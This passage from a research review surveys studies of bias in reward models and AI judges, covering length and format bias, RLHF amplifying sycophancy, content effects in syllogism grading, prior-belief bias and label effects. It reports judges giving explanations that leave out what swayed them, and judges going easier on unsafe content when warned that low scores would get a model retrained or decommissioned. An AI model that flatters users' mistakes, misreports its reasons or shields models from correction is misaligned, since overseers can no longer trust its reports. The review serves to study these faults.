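Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the biases from the reward models' activations, without retraining. For length, they ran a model on padded and concise correct answers, averaged its final activations for each kind, and subtracted one average from the other. This gives a direction p, scaled to length 1, along which the two kinds of answer differ. Whenever the model scores a new answer with activations h, they first remove the part of h that lies along p:

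new h = h − (p · h) p

The method worked well for length. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on padded correct answers rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, while its accuracy on concise ones hardly changed. DeBERTa's accuracy on padded answers fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, about the level of guessing, which suggests that it had relied on length alone for these problems. The method also nearly eliminated the penalty for hedging and, in some models, reduced the tendency to favour an answer because of its place in a list of options. Removing several of these directions at once lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

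The edit did not work for agreement with hints. On one collection of reasoning tasks, it cut Skywork-Qwen-8B's agreement with wrong hints from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions the model had originally got wrong, it also cut the share that the model answered correctly when given a right hint, from 57.0% to 16.8%. On maths questions, AllenAI-Llama-8B agreed with wrong hints more often after the edit.

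A further test suggests a reason. Using the models' activations, a simple classifier distinguished padded answers from concise ones almost perfectly in four of the five models, but in most of them it did little better than chance at distinguishing agreement with a wrong claim from agreement with a right one. If a model represents both kinds of agreement in much the same way, removing one will also remove the other.

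### Topic words and concrete detail

All these experiments concern an answer's form, its confidence or its attitude to the user. None swaps a vivid example for a dull one that supports the claim equally well, so they are only indirect evidence about the effect of the shark column's gory opening.

An experiment on shoe reviews comes closer, because it changed what the text was about. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) trained small reward models to prefer the correct label, positive or negative, for each review. In the training data, the positive reviews mentioned colour and the negative ones mentioned size. The researchers then weakened and reversed this pattern in the test data. In the worst case, an ordinary reward model's accuracy fell to 31%, compared with 49% for random scores. The model had learned to treat mentions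 of colour as a sign of a positive review, even when the review was negative.

In a similar test, Ng and colleagues paired the phrase "Yes, you are right" with correct answers in training. Worst-case accuracy fell to 47%, which is no better than guessing. In both tests the researchers planted the pattern themselves, and their reward models were much smaller than the ones developers use. The results show that a reward model can score a topic or phrase that accompanies quality instead of quality itself, but not how often developers' models do so.

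*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found that reward models chose vague versions of answers over the originals far more often than people did, which is evidence against a general preference for vivid detail. One original answer explained that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague version said that exercise helps with weight, supports health and improves well-being. But the vague answers also covered more ground, and most of the questions were about research on language processing, so a gripping story might still have a different effect.

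### How training amplifies a small skew

*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that biased examples making up less than 1% of the data were enough to give a reward model a significant bias towards a format. Later training exploited this bias, since changing an answer's format is usually easier than improving its content.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how this exploitation works. In an idealised version of RLHF, the trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to:

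original probability × exp(β × reward)

Here β is the strength of the training, which is larger when the penalty for departing from the original model is weaker. The people who chose lists 60% of the time gave lists a bonus of 0.41 points. If the original model writes lists half the time, the trained model writes them 60% of the time with β = 1, which matches people's choices. The share rises to 88% with β = 5 and 98% with β = 10, even though people's preference for lists has not changed.

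Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by having a language model write N answers and keeping the one with the highest score. This "best-of-N" selection depends only on the order of the scores, so the size of the bonus doesn't matter. If each answer is equally likely to be a list or a paragraph, and every list outscores every paragraph, even by only the 0.0156 points in the autumn leaves example, the highest-scoring of four answers will be a list about 94% of the time.

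The same mathematics shows that training won't amplify agreement with a user's false belief if the original model never endorses it, because there are no such answers to favour. A slight majority preference for agreement among raters isn't always enough either. Suppose that raters compare ten pairs of answers, each with one that agrees with the user's mistake and one that corrects it. In nine pairs 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer, and in the tenth only 1% do. Raters choose agreement 54% of the time overall. But these preferences imply that the agreeing answer scores 0.41 points higher in each of the nine pairs and 4.6 points lower in the tenth, so the correcting answers score slightly higher on average.

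Why raters favour agreement is less clear. Shapira and colleagues suggest that agreement may feel more supportive, or that raters sometimes share the user's mistake. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that raters under sustained strain may reward different things than they otherwise would, whether or not an answer agrees with anyone. Whatever the reason, *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows that stronger training can favour the accompanying feature over quality, particularly when the two occur together less often in use than in the training data.

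Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that were factually accurate, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, best-of-N selection produced more agreement as N grew. On the others it produced less, so stronger selection for reward made the answers to most questions more truthful. Overall, though, a language model trained with RLHF agreed with users' mistakes more often than the version without it.

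## Do AI judges separate the strength of an argument from its subject matter?

An AI judge that grades arguments by whether it accepts their conclusions will overrate weak arguments that have true conclusions and underrate strong arguments that start from false premises.

Researchers can test for this most cleanly with syllogisms, which are short arguments made of two premises and a conclusion. A syllogism is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, whatever it is about. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give these two examples:

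- All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk.
- All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers.

The first argument is valid, but its conclusion is unbelievable because one of its premises is false. The second has a true conclusion but is invalid. Its flaw is easier to see in an argument of the same form about a different subject: all insects need oxygen, mice need oxygen, therefore mice are insects. A judge that accepts the argument about roses but rejects the one about mice shows a content effect, a change in judged validity caused by an argument's subject.

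### People and early language models

People show content effects too. In a 1983 experiment by the psychologist Jonathan Evans and colleagues, participants accepted invalid syllogisms about 90% of the time if the conclusion was believable. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) tested people and language models on newly written syllogisms. The models included Chinchilla and GPT-3.5, which are now several generations old.

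Both people and models were more accurate when the believability of an argument's conclusion matched its validity. Their main mistake was to call an invalid argument valid because its conclusion was believable. When the conclusion was unbelievable, most of them relied more on the argument's form. Syllogisms that were hard for people also tended to be hard for the models.

The content effect depended on how hard the task was. Lampinen and colleagues also asked easier questions, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, with "seas are smaller than puddles" and "seas are bigger than puddles" as the possible answers. People and models both did well on these questions, and the content did not significantly affect their accuracy.

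Familiar content can also improve reasoning. In the Wason selection task, people see four cards and choose which ones to turn over to test a rule. Most choose wrongly if the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Many more choose correctly if the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, because they see that they need to check the cards for the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. Several of the models also did better with realistic rules.

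### Validity and plausibility inside a model

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked for the source of the content effect in the models' activations. They used 1,280 syllogisms, half with plausible conclusions (ones that are true in the real world) and half with implausible ones. They measured the content effect as the average of two differences in accuracy:

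content effect = ½ × [(valid, plausible − valid, implausible) + (invalid, implausible − invalid, plausible)]

A score of 0 means that plausibility doesn't affect accuracy, and a score of 1 means that it determines every verdict. The table gives results for two models, each answering either directly or after writing out its reasoning.

| Syllogisms | Qwen2.5-32B, direct | Qwen2.5-32B, with reasoning | Qwen3-14B, direct | Qwen3-14B, with reasoning |
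|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | 100.0% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 95.3% |
| Valid, implausible | 60.9% | 93.1% | 60.9% | 92.5% |
| Invalid, plausible | 67.5% | 86.6% | 90.8% | 99.1% |
| Invalid, implausible | 98.0% | 100.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| Content effect | 0.348 | 0.096 | 0.213 | 0.014 |

Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B each rejected about 39% of the valid syllogisms with implausible conclusions when they answered directly. Written reasoning removed most of the content effect (the tendency to judge an argument's validity by how plausible its conclusion is) in Qwen2.5-32B and nearly all of it in Qwen3-14B.

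To see how the models represent validity, the researchers recorded each model's activations just before it answered. They computed a direction from the syllogisms that the model called invalid to those it called valid, much as Fein and colleagues did for concise and padded answers. They computed a second direction by asking the model whether each conclusion, on its own, was true or false.

The directions for validity and plausibility were similar, with a cosine similarity of roughly 0.5 to 0.64 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). As a control, the researchers compared the validity direction with directions for two other concepts, including harmlessness, and found similarities between −0.17 and 0.13. "Harmless" is a favourable label, like "valid" and "true", so the overlap between validity and plausibility probably reflects more than a general tendency to approve.

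They then tested whether the overlap affects the models' answers by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations or subtracting it while the model works. In the later layers of Qwen2.5-32B, steering with each direction could reverse almost every verdict on its own task. In some of these layers, the plausibility direction also reversed a large share of the verdicts on validity, and the validity direction reversed verdicts on whether statements were true. The same happened in fewer layers of Qwen3-14B, which has a smaller content effect.

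Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, the content effect tended to be larger when the directions for validity and plausibility were more similar. But this similarity can't be the whole explanation, because written reasoning greatly reduced the content effect without significantly changing the similarity. Perhaps a model that has written out the steps can rely on them for its answer, even though its representations of validity and plausibility are still about as similar as before.

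Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to separate validity from plausibility. They subtracted a model's average activations on the true-or-false task from its average on the validity task, multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added the result to the model's activations while it judged syllogisms. In the layer where this worked best, Qwen2.5-32B's content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, and Qwen3-14B's fell from 0.213 to 0.043. Qwen2.5-32B still made almost as many mistakes, with overall accuracy rising only from 81.6% to 82.2%, but its mistakes no longer depended much on plausibility.

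The reason models represent the two concepts so similarly is unknown. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that valid arguments in the training data usually have true premises, so the data contains few arguments like the one about whales. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a related 2025 study, which found that language models learn ways of reasoning independent of content, but that these are entangled with the models' knowledge of the world.

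### Stronger models

The strongest models are rarely misled by how believable a conclusion is. Poddar and colleagues gave 160 syllogisms to 14 models and measured how much accuracy differed between syllogisms where logic and believability agreed and those where they conflicted. The gap averaged 10.8 percentage points. It was under 2 points for the four most accurate models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-20B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4.6) and 46.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B.

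The largest gaps are probably misleading. Half of the syllogisms used nonsense words such as "blargs", and their conclusions seem to have counted as unbelievable. The published totals imply that 58 of the 78 conflicting syllogisms were valid, but only 18 of the 82 others. A judge that called everything invalid would therefore score 26% on the first group and 78% on the second, a gap of 52 points, without being influenced by content. Llama 3.2 3B labelled only 16% of the valid syllogisms as valid, so much of its gap could come from a tendency to answer "invalid". The formula used by Bertolazzi and colleagues avoids this problem, because it gives a judge that calls everything invalid a content effect of 0.

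The small gaps are more trustworthy, because the four best models were at least 97% accurate on both groups. Gemini 2.5 Flash also gave the same verdict on 99% of syllogisms when nonsense replaced the meaningful words. In *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026), GPT-5 was 99.6% accurate on syllogisms with meaningful words and 100% accurate with long random symbols, a difference of one mistake in 256.

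Software can remove the subject matter altogether. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) built a system that converts each syllogism into its logical form and checks it against a table of the 24 valid forms. It got a perfect score on the English validity test of a 2026 competition on content effects. But no such table exists for the arguments in newspaper columns, where the premises only make a conclusion more or less likely.

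*DERELAB* (2026) tests something a little closer to everyday reasoning, where conclusions normally hold but new information can overturn them. It found a significant bias towards the earlier conclusion in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. One apparent exception was due to the order of the questions. As with the syllogisms, extended reasoning suppressed the bias in one model, Qwen3-32B.

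### Prior beliefs and persuasive arguments

*Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct study of everyday arguments. Its dataset, ConvinceQA, contains 27,756 arguments about 1,263 claims, of which 473 are subjective, 442 are misinformation and 348 are harmful. The arguments take different sides and range from a bare assertion to a well-developed case. Fifteen models rated the arguments' persuasiveness from 1 to 7.

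A bare assertion gives no reasons, so it should get a low score whether or not it is true. Human raters gave 1 out of 7 to both "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19". In the example that Zahraei and colleagues report, a model gave the first sentence a 1 and the second a 6. Its explanation cited the second sentence's "reliance on evidence and scientific consensus", although the sentence contains no evidence.

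For harmful claims, adding "not" raised the average score by 2.56 points for Aya-Expanse-8B, 2.51 for DeepSeek V3.2, 1.57 for GPT-4o mini and 0.78 for Qwen3-4B. The largest increase in any condition was 3.4 points out of a possible 6. Assertions that fitted a model's training could score 6 or 7, while well-crafted arguments for the other side scored 1 or 2, so these judges failed even to identify which text contained an argument.

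Zahraei and colleagues tested whether telling the judge to ignore whether it agrees with an argument would remove the bias. None of their four prompts, including one that asked for a judgment of the rhetoric alone, removed it for harmful claims or misinformation. They also report that instructions to judge independently increased the bias in 35% to 43% of conditions. This suggests that any benefit was unreliable, but it isn't good evidence that the instructions make the bias worse, because an instruction with no effect would also increase the bias in about half of the conditions by chance.

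#### What the judges wrote in their explanations

Zahraei and colleagues also read the explanations that eight models gave when they scored a bare assertion at least 5 out of 7. Of these explanations, 1% cited a specific invented source, 11% appealed to an unnamed scientific consensus, and the other 88% described the text as lacking evidence despite the high score. One model gave a 6 to the sentence "You cannot tell a person's sexual orientation by how they look or act", with the explanation that it "lacks supporting evidence or elaboration" but is a generally accepted truth.

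A developer who reads only the explanation might conclude that the judge had accounted for the weakness, as with some of the graders that Doddapaneni and colleagues tested.

#### Is it a mistake to find the truth persuasive?

The ambiguity of the word "persuasive" probably doesn't explain these scores. The word can mean "likely to convince a well-informed reader", and such a reader already accepts that bleach doesn't cure COVID-19. However, the instruction to judge rhetoric alone should have ruled out that meaning, and the human raters evidently took the question to be about the argument.

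To separate belief from truth, Zahraei and colleagues invented a person, Dr. Soriel Anvik, and trained a small model, OLMo-3 7B, on 1,002 documents praising him. The model's score for "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, and its score for one strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. Training on 836 critical documents had the opposite effect. The average changes were smaller, between about 1.0 and 1.7 points.

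The experiment shows that training a model to accept a claim can raise its scores for arguments on that side. The training was extreme, with 40 passes through the praising documents and 500 through the critical ones, so we can't infer from it how large the effect is in ordinary models. The experiment also doesn't fully answer the objection about truth, because the documents were the model's only information about Anvik, and it may still have been scoring the sentences by whether they seemed true.

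#### The stage of training that increases the bias

Zahraei and colleagues traced the bias through Tulu 3, an open model with a version available from each of its three training stages. The first stage trains the model to imitate sample answers. The second, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. The third rewards correct answers to questions whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems.

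With the first prompt, the gap between the true and false versions of misinformation claims was 2.44 points after the first stage, 3.29 after the second (DPO) and 3.14 after the third. For harmful claims, the gap was 1.97, 2.44 and 2.38. So DPO made an existing bias considerably larger, and the third stage barely changed it.

Zahraei and colleagues attribute the bias to the training data rather than the training method because the bias is present at every stage of training. But the DPO stage changed both the data and the method, so we can't tell from this comparison which one increased the bias. Training the model on the same preference data with a different method would be a better test.

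#### Essays, debates and supplied documents

The same bias appeared when seven of the models graded essays that were equally well written and had the same structure but argued for different conclusions. On harmful topics, Gemma 2 9B scored the essay with the unacceptable conclusion 3.40 points lower, GPT-4o mini scored it 2.76 points lower, and Llama 3.1 8B scored it only 0.24 points lower.

In a third task, two debaters gave speeches with identical structures, and the models scored each speaker. On harmful topics, Gemma 2 9B scored the debater on the true side 2.22 points higher, and OLMo-3 7B scored that debater 0.36 points higher. Asking OLMo-3 for explicit reasoning raised its gap to 2.86 points, whereas written reasoning had helped with syllogisms. Syllogisms can be judged by following a procedure, but in the debate task the written reasoning often turned to whether the speeches were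 factually accurate.

Models also overrode documents they had been given. When an authoritative document supported misinformation, Gemma 2 9B went against the document in 90% of cases and OLMo-3 7B in 19%. Rejecting a false document is right when checking a fact, but it is a mistake when reporting what the document says. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found the same mistake in judges that had to grade answers against a reference answer. Their scores became unreliable when the reference conflicted with what the judge had learned in training.

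Most of the judges in the study by Zahraei and colleagues were small or old models. The syllogism results suggest that stronger models may do better, but the strongest models of late 2026 still need to be tested in the same way on persuasive arguments.

### Debate speeches

AI judges can agree well with people about which speeches are good. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on 631 opening speeches about 76 topics. Human experts wrote 152 of the speeches, and automated systems of varying quality produced the rest. The speeches averaged about 600 words, and 15 people rated each one from 1 to 5.

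The strongest judges ranked the sources of the speeches much as people did, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.92. But they were harsher overall, especially towards the automated speeches. Qwen2.5-72B gave the human experts an average of about 4, as people did, but gave speeches by GPT-2, an early language model, about 1.5, almost two points below the human ratings. Its ranking would therefore be more useful than a fixed pass mark taken from human scores.

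These results don't show that the judges ignored what the speeches were about. Every speech supported its motion, so the benchmark has no matching speech for the other side. The difference between speeches by a human expert and by GPT-2 is also so large that a judge could rank them correctly from fluency and organisation alone.

AI judges do worse on shorter and more varied tests of argument quality. Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026) collected 46 tasks in *ArgBench* and concluded that assessing an argument's quality was the hardest of the five skills tested. The best model, GPT-4.1, averaged an F1 score of 0.477 on the quality tasks and 0.664 on tasks about an argument's perspective, such as whether it is for or against a motion. F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the correct labels it finds, and a perfect score is 1. Using a larger model helped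 less with quality than with most other skills. Some of the shortfall may come from the labels, since people often disagree about what makes an argument good.

### Fallacies and hasty generalisation

Hasty generalisation, drawing a broad conclusion from too few cases, is the fallacy closest to being misled by a vivid example. In *Truth or Sophistry?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) included it among ten fallacies used to argue models out of correct answers. They kept only questions that a model had answered correctly and for which it had not accepted a false answer stated without an argument. They then gave the model up to three fallacious arguments for that false answer. One was that silicon must be the most common element in the Earth's crust because sand is mostly silicon dioxide.

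Models varied widely in how well they resisted fallacious arguments. On one set of questions, DeepSeek-V3 resisted all three hasty generalisations 95.7% of the time, compared with 78.9% for GPT-4, 71.5% for Llama 3.1 405B and 44.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 405B did worse against equivocation, where a word changes meaning partway through an argument, resisting it only 19.3% of the time on the same questions.

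These figures may reflect more than bad reasoning. The researchers had an AI model invent false facts to support the wrong answers, then mixed them with real facts in the arguments. A model that changed its answer might have missed the flaw in the logic, or it might have accepted the invented facts as true. The models were also answering questions themselves, and a model that is swayed by a fallacy in conversation might still detect it when grading the argument.

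### Experiments that swap the example

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an AI judge's score changes when the example in an argument is replaced with an equally relevant but less vivid one and the claim stays the same. Two studies come close, one by changing the subject of a claim and the other by changing the whole argument.

Zahraei and colleagues built a second dataset, RevealQA, with 2,947 pairs of bare assertions that differ only in the group they mention. Gemma 2 9B gave 7 out of 7 for persuasiveness to "Black people should be allowed to own property" and 1 to the same sentence about white people, with the explanation that the sentence "perpetuates racism". Neither sentence gives a reason, so both should have scored the same. The researchers suggest that safety training is responsible. One widely used dataset has 42 examples that teach models to refuse claims of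 white superiority and none for claims of Black superiority. If the researchers are right, the model was reacting to a word that often appears in harmful texts. However, these pairs change whom the claim is about, whereas replacing an argument's example would leave its claim unchanged.

*Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that models often changed their answers after reading arguments for one side. Arguments written for a different question had less effect, and usually less still when that question was from a different subject area. So the models were responding to what the arguments said, not just to the presence of an argument. Because the experiment replaced whole arguments, it can't separate the effect of a good reason from that of a gripping story.

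The syllogism results can stand in for part of the missing experiment. They show that subject matter can change a judge's verdict on an argument's form even though the correct verdict stays the same, and that the effect can be very small in strong models. They provide little evidence about vividness, because an implausible claim like "Whales walk" is hardly gripping, and the gripping example in the shark column, a fatal attack, is entirely plausible. Syllogisms also contain no examples, and their subject matter is part of the claim itself.

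The prior-beliefs study suggests that a judge's existing beliefs could distort the results of the missing experiment. A judge that already accepts that sharks are less dangerous than people believe might give the column a high score whatever its opening says, even after an editor deletes the drowning figures. A tester who toned down the attack and saw no change in the score could then mistake the judge's agreement for careful reading. The experiment would need columns on both sides of the question, with pairs of examples that readers consider equally good evidence, and such pairs are hard to find for contested claims. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which studies competing legal arguments, points out that hard questions have no established right answer to check a judge's decision against.

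## Do labels and emotive details sway AI judges, and do they sway people more?

Pairs of equally good examples are hard to find. An easier experiment is to leave a text unchanged and put something irrelevant beside it. Researchers have added dates, authors' credentials, warnings about a verdict's consequences, and passages about unpleasant experiences. These experiments are only indirect evidence about the effect of examples, because the additions aren't part of the argument.

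### Dates, authors and credentials

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick the better text in 100 pairs of answers and 100 pairs of short stories. The answers came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Below each pair, the researchers added a sentence about each text, giving its supposed author or year. They then swapped the labels and asked again.

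GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when that answer was labeled 2025 and the second was labeled 1950. Swapping the labels lowered this to 42%, a difference of 30 percentage points. The table gives this difference for each pair of labels.

| Label favoured | GPT-4o, answers | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini 2.5 Flash, answers | Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 over 1950 | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
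| Human over AI | 4 | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| Human over unknown | 7 | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| AI over unknown | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

An "expert" label, which the researchers tried only with GPT-4o on the answers, beat "unknown" by 18 points.

These are net figures, so verdicts that moved towards a label cancel out any that moved away from it, and the labels may have changed more verdicts than the table suggests. The smallest figures are also unreliable with only 100 pairs. A shift of 4 points could come from just four verdicts that all changed in the same direction, which would happen one time in eight if each change were equally likely to go either way. Still, all twelve authorship comparisons point the same way, which makes the overall ranking (human, then AI, then unknown) more believable.

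In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad and colleagues extended the experiment to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The next table shows some of the results for stories.

| Judge | 2025 over 1950 | Human over AI | Educated over uneducated | Explanations that mention education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 7 | 19 | 3.0% |
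| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 45 | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 25 | 74 | 13.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 25 | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 11 | 46 | 5.5% |

Qwen3 235B's choice between two stories depended mostly on which author was labelled as educated. The judges also tended to favour older authors over younger ones, by as much as 29 points for Claude 3 Haiku on stories. Gender labels moved verdicts by at most 6 points, in no consistent direction, and ethnicity labels had similarly small effects. Developers may have trained their models to avoid gender and ethnic bias in particular, but the experiment doesn't test this.

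Dates and credentials can be relevant to a factual answer, which may be why GPT-4o favoured recent dates more strongly for answers than for stories. But relevance does little to justify Claude 3 Haiku's 71-point preference for recent dates in stories.

### What the explanations leave out

Each judge also had to give a short reason for its choice. In *The Silent Judge*, the judges cited qualities such as clarity and completeness and never mentioned a label.

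Most judges in the larger experiment mentioned the dates almost as rarely. Claude 3 Haiku's 71-point shift means that the dates decided its verdict on at least 71 of the 100 pairs of stories, yet none of its explanations mentioned a date. Gemma and Qwen were partial exceptions. They mentioned the year in 46% and 57% of their explanations for the factual answers, but still favoured the recent answer by 37 and 32 points.

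The author's ethnicity also appeared in 25% of Gemma's explanations for factual answers and 46% of Qwen's, although it had almost no effect on their verdicts. So whether an explanation mentions a label doesn't show whether the label influenced the verdict.

The silence is partly a result of the instructions. Judges had to give their verdict first and then briefly explain why the chosen text was better, so the explanation came too late to affect the verdict. Being asked why the text was better also encouraged them to praise it rather than list everything that had influenced their choice. A better test would look at what a judge writes before it decides.

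In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues tested a different kind of cue. They gave three judges 1,520 responses, ranging from clearly safe to overtly harmful, and varied one sentence in the instructions that described the consequences of the verdict. The judges became more lenient when warned that low scores would cause the evaluated model to be retrained or decommissioned. In the worst case, detection of unsafe content fell by 9.8 percentage points, a relative drop of 30%, which implies a fall from about 33% to 23%. The reasoning models never mentioned the warning in their working text.

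This cue is harder to defend than a date or a credential, because what happens to a model afterwards has no bearing on whether its answer was unsafe. The result also suggests that a developer who reads a judge's reasoning could miss the influence entirely. But 9.8 points is the largest effect the researchers found, so the typical effect was smaller.

Labels may change an AI judge's explanation without changing its verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked five small open models to compare two paraphrases of the same summary, one labelled as the work of a language model and the other as the work of older summarising software. In cases where the verdict stayed the same, explanations written with and without misleading labels differed by about 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1.

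A change that large is hard to believe. In the paper's formula, 0.5 already means that two explanations are unrelated, yet these supported the same verdict on the same summaries. They probably did change, but by less than reported.

The same experiment shows that a judge can easily invent a preference. With ordinary instructions and no labels, the models almost never called the two paraphrases equal. When the researchers showed them swapped labels and then revealed the true ones, the models changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. Some of these changes may have been a response to the correction itself, much as reward models responded to hints.

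### Unpleasant experiences and moral judgments

Labels carry little emotion, so testing them reveals little about the effect of vivid details. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested more emotive material in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* They collected 30 short passages and 30 images, each set split evenly into positive, neutral and negative items. In one positive passage, "you" make breakfast on a Saturday and settle down with the newspaper. In a neutral one, you brush out an elaborate hairdo after a party. In a negative one, you are waiting at a train station when a drunk man who smells of urine grabs your sleeve. The researchers left out extreme events, such as a death in the family, because these might excuse a person from ordinary duties.

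In the experiment closest to an AI judge's work, four models read a passage and then rated 500 unrelated everyday situations as good, acceptable or wrong. The table shows the average probability each model gave to "wrong".

| Model | No passage | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 51.3% | 33.8% | 46.7% | 99.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.2% | 47.5% | 51.7% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.2% | 34.6% | 43.1% | 80.7% |
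| GPT-4.1 | 55.0% | 47.4% | 61.2% | 86.5% |

After a negative passage, Gemma called almost everything "wrong". The neutral passages are the best comparison, because adding any text might change a verdict. Compared with them, the negative passages raised the probability of "wrong" by 24 to 53 points, so their emotional tone mattered. The positive passages lowered it by 4 to 14 points, but none of these decreases was statistically significant.

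The effects were much smaller when the right answer was obvious. In another test, the models chose between two actions, such as helping or ignoring a hit-and-run victim. GPT-4.1 gave the moral action a probability of 100.0% without a passage and 98.6% after a negative one. On dilemmas where both options broke a moral rule, negative passages shifted its probabilities by an average of 11.4 points in one direction or the other.

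Llama 3.2 3B was less steady even in the obvious cases. Its probability of choosing the moral action fell from 96.2% to 66.0% after a negative passage, but it also fell to 75.1% after a neutral one. About 70% of the drop therefore came from adding any passage at all. Without the neutral passages for comparison, the whole drop would have looked like an effect of emotion.

Images had weaker effects than text. On longer posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the text passages still changed verdicts, but the direction of the change varied by model. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and it made the effect larger in Gemma and Llama.

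It isn't clear that the models were misled the way a distracted reader would be. The passages addressed them as "you", so they may have answered as a person who had just had a bad morning. In its written reasoning about one scenario, Qwen3 4B considered that the user might be "in a bad mood" and tried to work out what such a person would do. An operator who wanted a verdict on the situation would still get a bad one. But the train station passage came before the text being judged, whereas the shark attack is part of the column, and an argument grader has to read it to follow the argument.

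Shaw and colleagues did not test people. They took the idea from older psychology experiments, in which people were more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower.

### Source labels and logical fallacies

In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked both people and models to read comments on news stories and rate how logical each was from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be right because it is traditional. Each of the 505 participants saw one label on every comment: human, AI, human with AI assistance, AI with human assistance, or none.

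The labels made no difference to people's ratings of the sound comments, which averaged 3.84, but they strongly affected ratings of the fallacious ones. These averaged 2.40 with no label and 2.53 with the AI label, but 3.35 with the human label and 3.37 with "human with AI assistance". Participants who saw either of the last two labels also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests that they read less critically.

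GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments under the same labels. The models' ratings of logic did not differ significantly between any two labels.

A good judge needs to distinguish sound comments from fallacious ones as well as be steady. Without a label, people rated sound comments about 1.4 points above fallacious ones. The gap was 1.24 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.70 for GPT-5.2 and 0.66 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the models had better invariance, but people who saw no label had better sensitivity. The human label cut people's gap to about 0.5 points, which was smaller than any of the models' gaps.

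People and models also missed different fallacies. People were relatively lenient towards hasty generalisation, and the models towards appeals to nature and tradition.

### Sympathetic defendants

Experienced professionals can be swayed too. In a 2016 experiment, Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave 31 US federal judges an appeal based on a real war crimes case. Some read about a defendant who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation. Others read about one who showed no remorse and mocked the court. The defendant's character was meant to be legally irrelevant. The researchers also varied whether an earlier decision supported upholding the conviction.

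Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave the same case to GPT-4o 100 times, 25 for each version, and compared its decisions with those of the federal judges and of law students from a later experiment. When the earlier decision supported the conviction, the three groups upheld it at these rates:

| Defendant | Federal judges | Law students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
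| Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |

Only about eight federal judges saw each version of the case, so their percentages are rough. But across all four versions, the judges were significantly harsher on the unsympathetic defendant, and GPT-4o was not.

None of the federal judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. So people, like AI, can leave an influence out of their explanations, although we can't tell whether these judges concealed it or were unaware of it.

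Posner and Saran don't conclude that GPT-4o is the better judge. The law students also ignored sympathy, and few people would prefer a student to an experienced judge. They argue that judges may have good reasons to depart from a rule when it would produce a bad result. They also accept that remorse might have some bearing on what the defendant intended.

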